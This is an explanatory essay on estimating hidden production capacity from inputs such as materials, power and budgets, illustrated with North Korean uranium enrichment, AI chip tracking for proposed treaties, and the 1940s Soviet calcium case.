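# Estimating covert production capacity from input bottlenecks and budgets

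## What is estimated, and from what

An estimate of covert production capacity uses a closed or hidden plant's inputs to work out how much it could make. These inputs include raw materials, machines, floor space, workers, electricity and money. Intelligence services have used this method since at least the 1940s for uranium, aircraft, missiles and munitions. Researchers who study how governments might police agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to chip factories, stocks of AI chips and the training of large models. The estimate is an inference, often with a wide margin of error, and usually covers what a plant could make, which may differ considerably from what it does make.

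### A plant seen from outside

North Korea's newest uranium enrichment plant, at the country's main nuclear complex in Yongbyon, is a typical case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, but satellite images show the plant's exterior. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the first excavation to mid-December 2024 and the finished shell to early June 2025. The main building measures about 120 by 48 metres. A line of pylons brings in power from the north, and the site has cooling units, fuel tanks and a probable standby generator. An older plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, has similar dimensions, power supply and cooling.

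Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, used this kind of evidence to estimate how much a plant still under construction could produce. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope of uranium from the heavier one, linked in groups called cascades. Lewis and Lair measured the central hall at about 95 by 24 metres. They judged how closely the machines would stand from North Korean state media photographs of other halls, the newer of which are more crowded than the old one at Kangson. They calculated that the new hall could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades of 164 machines each. North Korean scientists have claimed that one machine does about 4 kilograms of separative work a year (kg SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort), which fits both the Pakistani design that North Korea copied and customs data on imported components.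 At that rate, the hall could do between 15,744 and 20,992 kg SWU a year, enough to produce 73 to 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

State media published photographs of the interior in June 2026. In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA concluded that the building could house up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*. That matches Lewis and Lair's middle scenario, but the match is weaker support than it looks because the two counts assume different layouts. The IAEA places cascades on two floors, whereas Lewis and Lair had filled the floor area of a single hall. Both counts are also inferred from pictures. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in the spring that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, as Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons* reported.

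### Capacity, output and stock

Capacity is what a plant could make in a period, output is what it did make, and stock is what has accumulated. Lewis and Lair's figures are all capacities. They estimate that North Korea's existing halls could produce 232 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, including 37 kilograms from an annex at Kangson completed in 2024. But in August 2026 the IAEA reported signs that the annex had begun operating only in January of that year. Treating the estimate as output for 2025 would therefore include 37 kilograms that the annex probably did not make.

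Stocks are misleading in a different way, because they depend on past production. CSIS quotes a South Korean minister's estimate that North Korea has extracted around 100 kilograms of plutonium in 30 years, including 16 kilograms in the last year. The 30-year average is a little over 3 kilograms a year, a fifth of the recent rate. If North Korea had produced at the recent rate for all 30 years, it would have extracted 480 kilograms, almost five times the estimated stock. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites a Federation of American Scientists figure of about 60 warheads. That figure also reflects decades of production, so it is little guide to how many warheads' worth of material the country can now make each year.

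### Five terms

An *input coefficient* is the quantity of an input that one unit of output requires. Lewis and Lair's figures imply about 215 kg SWU for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium. This coefficient varies with the level of enrichment and with how much of the useful isotope the operators leave in the waste. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, puts North Korea's total capacity with the new plant at 90,900 kg SWU a year, or about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is 242 kg SWU per kilogram. Lewis and Lair's table, with the new plant added, comes to between 65,600 and 70,848 kg SWU and between 305 and 330 kilograms. VERTIC's estimate is about a third higher in separative work but less than a quarter higher in uranium, because it uses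 a higher coefficient.

A *bottleneck* is the input whose available supply permits the least output and so limits the total. American officers who followed the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s already used the word, as one of them, Lowenhaupt, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In mid-1949 they estimated that the Soviet stockpile of purified calcium, which chemists use to make uranium metal, was enough for 1,500 tons of metal, while the ore would probably yield 850 tons, which would make ore the bottleneck.

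A *ceiling* is the most that the inputs could have produced, not a best estimate of what they did produce. The figure of 98 kilograms a year at Yongbyon is close to a ceiling, because Lewis and Lair describe the 32 cascades it is based on as a worst case. It is a ceiling only if each machine performs as they assume and the machines occupy a single floor.

Many inputs also have ordinary uses. The *diversion share* is the fraction of such an input that goes to the hidden programme. If a factory produced 30 tons of calcium a month, of which makers of radio valves took 5 and the hidden programme took the rest, the diversion share would be five-sixths.

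The *residual* is the quantity left when known uses are subtracted from an estimated total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives an example for AI chips. Of about 20.2 million chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so the residual should not be read as a count of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the unexplained number to around a million. Any error in the total also carries over in full to the residual. If the true total were a tenth lower than 20.2 million, the residual would shrink by nearly half.

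### Three kinds of concealment

A government can keep a whole factory secret, report less than a known factory makes, or declare a stock honestly and hide what it does with it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary makes similar distinctions for states that have placed all their nuclear material under inspection. The agency looks for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, undeclared production at declared sites, and the diversion of declared material to weapons or unknown purposes. The glossary's example of undeclared production is a reactor under safeguards whose operators irradiate uranium targets and remove them for the plutonium. The search for wholly undeclared sites became much more important in the 1990s, after the discovery of secret activities in some states that had accepted inspections.

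If a factory is secret, an analyst has to infer from its inputs both that it exists and how much it could make. If the factory is known, the analyst can subtract its reported output from its capacity to find the most its owner could have kept back. Production inputs are little help in estimating the hidden use of a known stock, which is limited by the size of the stock and the time available.

All three have counterparts in AI: a secret chip factory, unrecorded chips from a known factory, and an undeclared training run at a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding the chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate tasks. For the second task, they propose that a data centre keep a register of its chips' activity and show that the residual, its unexplained chip-hours, is too small for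 a forbidden run.

### What outsiders can observe

Traded materials and machines are often the easiest inputs to follow, because both the seller and the buyer have records. Customs data helped Lewis and Lair identify the North Korean centrifuge. For AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the suppliers of other specialised data-centre components. Inputs are easier to follow when few firms sell them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and that one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. This is one reason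 they prefer tracking chips from production to searching for secret data centres.

Raw ore is harder to count. Outsiders estimate it from geological surveys, visible mine workings and reports of rail shipments, and a state may have deposits that foreigners don't know about.

Satellite images show a building's floor space, but not how many storeys are in use or how densely the machines are packed. Electricity use leaves traces in power lines, substations, cooling equipment and utility records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, need about 6 megawatts, similar to the demand of 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten use a slightly lower ratio, 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, and judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above that size if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 100 such chips fits in a shipping container and has no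 distinctive appearance. Even a large load does not identify its user, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. There are also many large data centres to tell apart, with Koopmanschap and Barten citing an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts.

Evidence about the workforce comes from defectors, returning foreign specialists, job advertisements, and the cars and housing around a site. Evidence about money comes from published budgets and company accounts. Because almost everything costs money, it is both the most general input and the least specific. Converting a sum into a quantity of weapons or chips requires a price, which secret programmes rarely publish.

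### Chips and computing

Making an AI chip starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. Lithography machines project each pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch and deposit material, and the whole sequence takes months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, each called a die once it is cut out. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work, so a wafer with 60 dies and a yield of 70 per cent gives 42 good ones. In the packaging stage, another plant mounts the working die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. An H100 contains one logic die and five HBM stacks, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and the later H200 has the same die with six. An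 estimate of chip output can therefore start from wafers, memory or packaging, and any of them may be the bottleneck.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If 10,000 chips each have a theoretical peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak (its utilisation), they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e.

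The distinction between capacity and output also applies to computing, where capacity is measured in FLOP/s and output in FLOP. Proposed treaties use both. Koopmanschap and Barten list prohibitions that begin at 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a training run, and others that begin at 10<sup>19</sup> or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for a cluster of chips. A small cluster can exceed a limit on FLOP if it runs long enough, even if its speed stays far below the limit on FLOP/s.

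The H100e compares chips by their rated performance, and two chips with equal ratings may perform differently in practice. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which can be some time before they are used, and it does not subtract retired chips. It builds its totals from company accounts, disclosures and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e.

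### Why the tests are historical

Outsiders can't yet tell how accurate the estimates for Yongbyon or the world's AI chips are, because they don't have the true figures. Agreement among analysts is weak evidence of accuracy when they work from the same photographs and earnings reports. Better evidence comes from past cases in which outsiders committed to an estimate and later learned the true figure from captured records, inspections, opened archives or the testimony of former plant staff. These cases show how large the errors were, and often which coefficient or assumption caused them.

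These cases are still a selected sample. A programme is included only if someone noticed it, made an estimate and later learned the truth, usually after a defeat, a collapse or a forced disclosure. Secret plants that nobody ever found are missing. The cases can therefore show how far estimates tend to miss once analysts know where to look, but they give much less evidence of how often analysts fail to look at all. Secrecy also affects what historians can read. The CIA removed passages from Lowenhaupt's account of his own team's work before releasing it.

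The sample should also include false alarms, which are easily forgotten because there is no output to compare with the estimate. In 1998 American officials suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ni, in North Korea, was nuclear. Inspectors who visited in 1999 found empty tunnels. CSIS cites that visit as a reason to be cautious about calling any North Korean building a nuclear plant before someone has been inside.

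## From inputs to a ceiling, an estimate and an error range

An analyst who knows the inputs to a hidden plant can calculate the ceiling on its output with the *fixed-proportions* model, which economists use for ordinary industry. The model assumes that each unit of output needs a set quantity of every input. Economists also call it the Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who in 1936 made it the basis of input-output analysis, the study of how industries supply one another.

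### The ceiling formula

To find the attainable output, as ten Raa explains in *Fixed Coefficients Production Function*, one divides the available quantity of each input by its input coefficient and takes the smallest result. Hidden programmes often share their inputs with ordinary users, so the analyst first multiplies each supply by its diversion share:

output ≤ the smallest value, over all inputs, of (supply × diversion share ÷ input coefficient)

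Suppose a hidden programme makes AI chips, each with one logic die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The figures below are invented, except for the figure of 42 good dies per wafer, which comes from the earlier example.

| Input | Supply in a year | Diversion share | Needed per chip | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 60% | 1/42 of a wafer | 252,000 chips |
| Memory | 1.2 million stacks | 75% | 5 stacks | 180,000 chips |
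| Packaging | 220,000 places on the line | 100% | 1 place | 220,000 chips |

Memory is the bottleneck and limits the programme to 180,000 chips. If it processed all its wafers, it would have 72,000 good dies left over. Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* gives a simpler case of the same waste: if production needs one machine and two workers, a firm with two machines and two workers leaves one machine idle. Better information about wafers would change the ceiling only if it cut the wafer figure by more than 28 per cent.

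Money needs a slightly different formula, because a programme has to pay for buildings and equipment before it makes anything:

output ≤ (budget − fixed costs) ÷ unit cost

With a budget of $2.5 billion, fixed costs of $1 billion and a cost of $10,000 for each chip, the programme can afford 150,000 chips, so money replaces memory as the bottleneck. An analyst who forgot the fixed costs would get 250,000. If the programme had bought half its equipment in earlier years, this year's fixed costs would be $500 million, the budget would cover 200,000 chips, and memory would be the bottleneck again.

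These results are ceilings only if every figure is set at whichever end of its range permits the most output. That means a high supply, a high diversion share and a low input coefficient, or, for money, low fixed and unit costs. An analyst who knows nothing about the diversion share can set it at 100 per cent. In the example, leaving money aside, that raises the wafer ceiling to 420,000 chips and the memory ceiling to 240,000, and packaging then limits the total to 220,000. The higher figure is safer but less informative, since ordinary users certainly take some of the supply.

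### Where the assumptions fail

Fixed proportions describe one plant better than a whole industry. Ten Raa notes that input coefficients tend to be stable within a firm, whose managers know how many workers each machine needs, but differ between firms. If wages rise relative to interest rates, firms that use a lot of labour may close while firms that use a lot of machinery expand. The national average then changes even though no firm has changed its own input proportions. A government that moves secret work from an old plant to a new one changes an outsider's coefficient in the same way.

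The model is popular partly because analysts can calculate its coefficients from a single observation of a plant's inputs and output. This suits intelligence work, where one captured ledger or one factory visit may be the only evidence. But a coefficient from a plant's first months includes material wasted while workers were learning the process. If a ledger from that period shows 12 tonnes of ore per unit and the plant now needs only 9, ceilings calculated from the old figure will be a quarter too low.

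The model allows no substitution between inputs (Zhou and Kuosmanen, 2024). But secret programmes have strong reasons to look for substitutes, especially when foreign suppliers refuse to sell the best material. If the chip makers in the example redesigned their product to use four memory stacks, the memory ceiling would rise to 225,000 chips, and packaging would become the bottleneck at 220,000. The redesigned chips would have less memory, so a count of chips would overstate the gain. An entirely different production method needs its own recipe and ceiling. The analyst adds the two ceilings together if the methods do not compete for the same inputs.

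"Supply" in the formula means domestic production plus imports and withdrawals from stock, minus exports. A hidden stock of 200,000 memory stacks would allow 40,000 more chips, which is 22 per cent of the ceiling for one year but only 4 per cent of the ceiling for five. Unknown stocks therefore distort estimates most over short periods, whereas unseen imports can recur every year. A country can also bypass a bottleneck altogether by importing half-finished goods. If it smuggles in finished dies, for example, it does not need the wafers an analyst is counting.

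Imports also complicate estimates based on electricity and labour. Ten Raa separates the direct coefficient, the energy a plant uses to make a product, from the total coefficient, which adds the energy used to make the materials, the materials for those materials, and so on. Input-output economists add up this series with the *Leontief inverse*, 1 + A + A<sup>2</sup> + …, where A is a table of how much of each product goes into each other product. Suppose a unit takes 10 megawatt-hours at the plant and contains 2 tonnes of a metal that takes 15 megawatt-hours a tonne to smelt. The direct coefficient is 10 and the total is 40. An analyst who measures the plant's own power line should use 10, but one who starts from 40,000 megawatt-hours missing from the national accounts should use 40, which gives 1,000 units. If the country imports the metal, the second analyst should also use 10, which gives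 4,000.

Assuming full use makes estimates too high, because plants stop for repairs, wait for parts and run short of trained staff. The ceiling remains valid, but a best estimate has to multiply it by the share of capacity in use. At 70 per cent, the ceiling of 180,000 chips becomes an estimate of 126,000. The Kangson annex was apparently still idle in 2025, so the right share for that year was probably zero.

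### Errors that multiply

A best estimate from a single input is therefore the supply multiplied by the diversion share and the share of capacity in use, then divided by the input coefficient. All four factors are uncertain. Suppose an analyst knows each one within a factor of 1.5, meaning there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal. Lognormal errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding.

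On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent errors add, so four equal errors give a spread √4, or 2, times as wide as one of them. If each input is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25, and an estimate of 100,000 chips would have a 90 per cent range of about 44,000 to 225,000. If all four errors moved together, the factor would be 1.5<sup>4</sup>, about 5, and the range would be about 20,000 to 506,000. Multiplying four worst cases gives the top of this wider range, which may serve as a ceiling but is a poor guide to what the plant probably made.

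The arithmetic also shows where further research is worthwhile. Knowing one of the four factors exactly would narrow the uncertainty only from a factor of 2.25 to 2.02. But if an analyst knows three factors within 10 per cent and the fourth only within a factor of 2, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2.04. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the fourth factor, so more work on the other three would help little. For a dual-use input, the poorly known factor will often be the diversion share.

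### The lowest of several ceilings

Taking the smallest of several uncertain ceilings biases the result downward. Suppose that three inputs each permit exactly 100 units, and that an analyst estimates the three ceilings independently, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 20. Each estimate is correct on average, but the smallest has an expected value of about 83, because it is the one that errors have pushed down the most (or up the least). It falls below 100 seven times out of eight, and the analyst would then rule out output that the plant could reach.

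*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the opposite bias, which arises when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. If three options have the same true value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The bias grows with the number of estimates. With ten equal ceilings instead of three, the expected minimum would be about 69, so a longer list of inputs can make the same plant look less capable. The bias is much smaller when one input is clearly scarcer than the others. With two true ceilings of 100 and 140 and the same standard deviation, the expected minimum is 99.

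Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, address this problem for economists, who often have several upper limits on one unknown quantity. They add a margin to each estimated limit, equal to a chosen multiple of its standard error, before taking the minimum. Unbiased estimates are impossible in general, so they aim for a corrected upper limit that is at or above the true one at least half the time. In the example with three ceilings of 100, this requires a margin of about 16 on each estimate, or about 42 for an analyst who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time.

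This correction also prevents a very imprecise estimate from setting the ceiling. Suppose that customs records give a limit of 180 units with a standard error of 10, while a guess about labour gives 160 with a standard error of 60. The simple minimum is 160, which comes from the guess. With a margin of two standard errors, the customs limit becomes 200 and the labour limit 280, so the customs records set the ceiling.

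### Small remainders of large totals

Many estimates of hidden production start with an estimated total and subtract what the owner has declared, a method that works better for finding a large hidden share than a small one. Suppose an analyst estimates a country's total output of some item at 1,000,000, plus or minus 5 per cent, and the country declares 950,000. The total's error of 50,000 carries over to the residual, which is therefore 50,000 plus or minus 50,000. This is a 100 per cent error, and the range includes zero. If the country had declared only 500,000, the residual would be 500,000 plus or minus 50,000, which would be strong evidence of concealment.

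Nuclear inspectors have a formal version of this calculation. For each part of a plant, they take the opening stock, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with the closing stock. The IAEA calls the difference *material unaccounted for*. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other figure needs investigation. For loose material, such as powders, liquids and gases, the IAEA expects some difference even when nothing has been diverted, because no measurement is exact and some material stays in the equipment. The difference can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

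The normal level of uncertainty depends on the process. The IAEA's standards, which are based on operating experience from the 1970s, give a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for separate waste stores. A small percentage of a large flow can still be a lot of material. At a plant that reprocesses 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 8 kilograms, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb.

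According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a loss is hard to detect if it is small compared with the normal spread of the differences. Suppose inspectors at the 800-kilogram plant set their alarm so that honest operation triggers it in one year out of twenty. The threshold is then about 13 kilograms. If someone removes 8 kilograms in a year, the alarm has only about a one-in-four chance of going off. The chance reaches 95 per cent only when the loss is about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs.

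Inspectors at such a plant can weigh the material themselves, but outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, which it equates to 5,000 weapons, in estimates of past enriched uranium production. Subtracting the material accounted for from such a total could not reveal a secret reserve of a few dozen warheads. The difference may also result entirely from lost records and poor measurement, a possibility that mattered greatly when inspectors in Iraq could not account for weapons materials.

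AI chips can be counted individually, so a complete register of them should leave no residual. Estimates based on wafers or company revenue instead have errors like those in accounting for loose material. A residual can still set a limit. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten use the number of untraced chips as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

### Errors in common

Averaging several estimates reduces the error only to the extent that their errors are independent. If four estimates each have a standard deviation of 20 and independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 15.8. The general formula for the variance of the average is

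σ<sup>2</sup> × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

where σ is the standard deviation of each estimate, ρ the correlation and n the number of estimates. As n grows, the second term disappears but the first does not. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand estimates leave a standard deviation of about 14, no better than two independent ones would give. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established this kind of limit: a set of dependent sources contains only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

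Correlated estimates also look more accurate than they are, because the error they share does not appear in the differences between them. In the example with four estimates and a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who judged the accuracy of the average from those differences would typically put its standard deviation at about 7, when the true figure is 15.8.

Shared errors usually come from a shared coefficient. Suppose three teams count the centrifuges in a hall from different photographs, but all assume that each machine does 4 kilograms of separative work a year. If the true figure is 5, all three estimates will be a fifth too low, however well the teams count. A shared coefficient also widens the error on a total for several plants. Suppose the estimate for each of ten plants is 100 units, plus or minus 20. The total is 1,000 plus or minus 63 if the errors are independent, but plus or minus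 200 if they all come from one wrong coefficient.

Errors do not necessarily average out over time either. Sandia National Laboratories assumes that measurement biases behave like random errors over long enough periods. That is reasonable for a plant whose staff keep recalibrating their instruments, where independent errors of 8 kilograms a year would add up to about 25 kilograms over ten years. But an outsider who uses the same wrong coefficient every year repeats the same error, and would be off by 80 kilograms after ten years.

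Correlation has one small benefit. It reduces the bias of the minimum, because the ceilings are less likely to be far apart. Three ceilings whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 have an expected minimum of 88 instead of 83.

### Combining evidence by Bayes' rule

A second source of evidence helps an analyst only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Physical traces at a site can be such a source. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) describes *nuclear archaeology*, in which scientists reconstruct a reactor's past operation from samples of its structure or, in this proposal, its waste. An error in estimating a country's ore supply would not affect such a measurement. But someone has to collect the samples, and the work on waste so far is limited to preliminary simulations.

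Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining evidence of different kinds. The analyst starts with the prior odds that a hypothesis is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds that a building is an enrichment plant are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The analyst then learns that the building has a heavy power line, which 90 per cent of enrichment plants would have but only 30 per cent of other industrial buildings would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent.

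The CIA experimented with this method, and Zlotnick, one of the analysts who took part, reported on the results in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Participants judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer updated the odds. The method was attractive because people seemed better at judging single pieces of evidence than at weighing all of it together. Critics replied that analysts would never agree on the numbers, and Zlotnick answered that they disagree just as much when they use words.

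He was more concerned about evidence that is not independent. Suppose that the building also has large cooling units, and that these are four times as common at enrichment plants as at other buildings. Multiplying again would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But most buildings with a heavy power supply need cooling, so among those buildings cooling units might be only 1.2 times as common at enrichment plants as at the others. The correct probability would be 47 per cent.

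Unreliable sources also weaken the evidence. Suppose an informant who always answered honestly would report a plant 90 per cent of the time if there was one and 10 per cent of the time if there was not. His report would have a likelihood ratio of 9. If he made up half his reports by tossing a coin, the ratio would fall to about 2.3. Analysts who judge a report's reliability partly by whether it fits what they already believe, as Zlotnick warned they do, count the prior twice.

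The same rule applies to quantities. If the sources are independent and their errors are normal, each estimate's weight is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose that electricity use suggests an output of 100 kilograms with a standard deviation of 20, deliveries of material suggest 130 with a standard deviation of 30, and experience of similar plants gives a prior of 80 with a standard deviation of 40. The combined estimate is 105 kilograms with a standard deviation of 15. If the standard deviation given for a source is too small, that source gets too much weight and pulls the combined estimate towards its own.

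*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) combines two signals from a known enrichment plant, the time between shipments and the average power use. In its simulations, the plant sells low-enriched uranium and secretly makes only about a kilogram of weapons material, which slightly increases one or both signals. In one scenario, the secret work begins after the thousandth shipment, so the observer has a long record of honest operation for comparison. There would be no such record if the plant had cheated from the start. A larger customer order could also lengthen the time between shipments.

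### Why a high ceiling is not evidence of production

Analysts should not average ceilings, because each one only sets a limit. With wafers for 252,000 chips and memory for 180,000, output can be at most 180,000, so the average of 216,000 is too high. Under Bayes' rule, a ceiling rules out the output levels above it and leaves the relative odds of those below it unchanged.

Suppose that an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that a country secretly makes AI chips and, if it does, considers every annual output up to 400,000 equally likely. The analyst then learns for certain that output cannot exceed 180,000. This rules out the outputs that accounted for 11 of the 20 percentage points. The remaining 9 points, together with the 80 for no secret production, make 89, so the chance of secret production falls to 9 in 89, or about 10 per cent. A ceiling of 400,000 or more would have ruled out nothing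 and left the chance at 20 per cent. A ceiling can lower the probability of secret production but cannot raise it, however high the ceiling is. The absence of an essential input, with no substitute, stock or import, can reduce the probability to zero.

The inputs may also be evidence of a secret programme, if a country would be more likely to have them with a programme than without one. Zlotnick calls such evidence *diagnostic*. A country with a large phone industry would own wafers and lithography machines in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, even if the machines could make a million AI chips a year. But if half of all secret programmes would buy certain parts with no ordinary use, and only one in a hundred countries without a programme would, the likelihood ratio for such a purchase is 50. The 20 per cent probability then rises to 93 per cent,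 even if the parts are enough for only a few hundred chips.

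## Calcium shipments and the first Soviet reactors

Between 1946 and 1949, American and British intelligence officers tried to estimate the size of the Soviet atomic bomb programme from its calcium supply. The Soviet Union was building reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. The reactors ran on uranium metal, which Soviet chemists made by heating a uranium compound with calcium to remove the other elements. Much of the calcium came from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where Western informants could count it. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case for the Manhattan District (the wartime American bomb project) and then for the CIA, later wrote two accounts of it for the agency's classified journal.

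### Ordinary uses of calcium

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld reported in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day and sending it east. He misunderstood what the calcium was for, but Lowenhaupt's section recognised the material. Technical reports on the wartime German atomic project showed that a Berlin firm, Auergesellschaft, had used calcium to make uranium metal. Intercepted letters showed that the firm's leading expert, Nikolaus Riehl, was now in the Soviet Union with his research team. By mid-January 1947 further reports had confirmed the work at Bitterfeld and put the Soviet requirement at 30 tonnes a month, twice the rate the engineer had reported.

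The officers then looked for innocent explanations. Former Bitterfeld engineers told them that during the war the plant had made about 5 tonnes a month of fairly pure calcium for radio valves. It had also made some 20 tonnes a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States only two firms made the metal, and non-atomic customers took just 3 to 5 tonnes a year. British officers surveyed users in Britain and on the continent to check that they were not mistaking an ordinary use for an atomic one.

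The purity that the Soviet customer demanded was stronger evidence that the calcium was for reactors than the volume ordered. Wartime Germany had used about 25 tonnes of calcium metal and alloys a month, so a country rebuilding its railways might have had a use for much of a 30-tonne order.

### Purity and destination

Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that some elements, boron above all, absorb so many neutrons that even traces in the fuel can stop a reactor. Impurities in the calcium can pass into the uranium, so workers have to distil the calcium by boiling it in a vacuum and collecting the vapour as clean metal. The Soviet specification for distilled calcium allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, which was far purer than makers of bearings and radio valves needed. By late 1947 Spedding had analysed samples from Bitterfeld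 and found them pure enough for American reactors.

The specification therefore indicated the calcium's intended use, which the tonnage did not. It also implied that close to 100 per cent of the distilled metal was diverted.

The analysts missed another clue in the same figures. A reactor of this type needs a moderator to slow neutrons down, and the practical choices were graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). Heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities in their fuel, so a country that planned to build only those could have accepted less pure calcium. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody concluded that the first Soviet reactor would use graphite. He supposes that the Americans used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor and assumed the Soviets might too.

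Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, reports that British intelligence learned in 1946 that a ten-tonne wagon of uranium ore left Czechoslovakia every ten days for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. A German scientist who had met Riehl there fled to the West and described uranium production on an industrial scale. Then a source with access to the Bitterfeld firm's files supplied a document showing that three wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. A town that received both ore and calcium by the wagonload almost certainly had a uranium metal factory. Other reports had named Zaporozhye, Leningrad and several other destinations, and Lowenhaupt admits his team was "lucky — or wise" to settle on Elektrostal.

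### From calcium to plutonium

Engineers at Bitterfeld had also designed calcium plants to be built in the Soviet Union. The analysts inferred from the designs that the plants could produce 30 tonnes of raw calcium a month, or about 25 tonnes after distillation. They calculated that this would be enough to make 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium metal.

Chemistry provides a check on that figure. In the usual process, each uranium atom starts out bound to four fluorine atoms, and each calcium atom can remove two of them. The reaction therefore needs two calcium atoms, with an atomic weight of 40 each, for every uranium atom, with a weight of 238:

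238 ÷ (2 × 40) ≈ 3 tonnes of uranium per tonne of calcium

In mid-1949 the analysts estimated that 680 tonnes of calcium could make 1,500 tonnes of uranium, or 2.2 tonnes of uranium per tonne of calcium. This ratio is about three-quarters of the chemical maximum and allows for roughly a third more calcium than the reaction needs. They based the allowance on the work of Union Carbide, an American chemical company that made calcium. In 1948 the company had studied the Bitterfeld data and estimated how efficiently each stage would run. The analysts were unsure at first which compound Riehl was using, but this did not matter much because the maximum is the same for uranium dioxide.

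This coefficient, the amount of uranium produced per tonne of calcium, is unusually well defined. However skilled the Soviet chemists were, 25 tonnes of calcium could have made at most about 75 tonnes of uranium, only a quarter above the top of the analysts' range.

The next step, from uranium to plutonium, was less certain. Operators who leave fuel in a reactor for longer get more plutonium from each tonne, and the analysts considered 200 to 400 grams per tonne reasonable. The whole chain then looks like this:

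| Material | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled calcium | 25 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Uranium metal | 50–60 tonnes | 600–720 tonnes |
| Plutonium | 10–24 kg | 120–288 kg |

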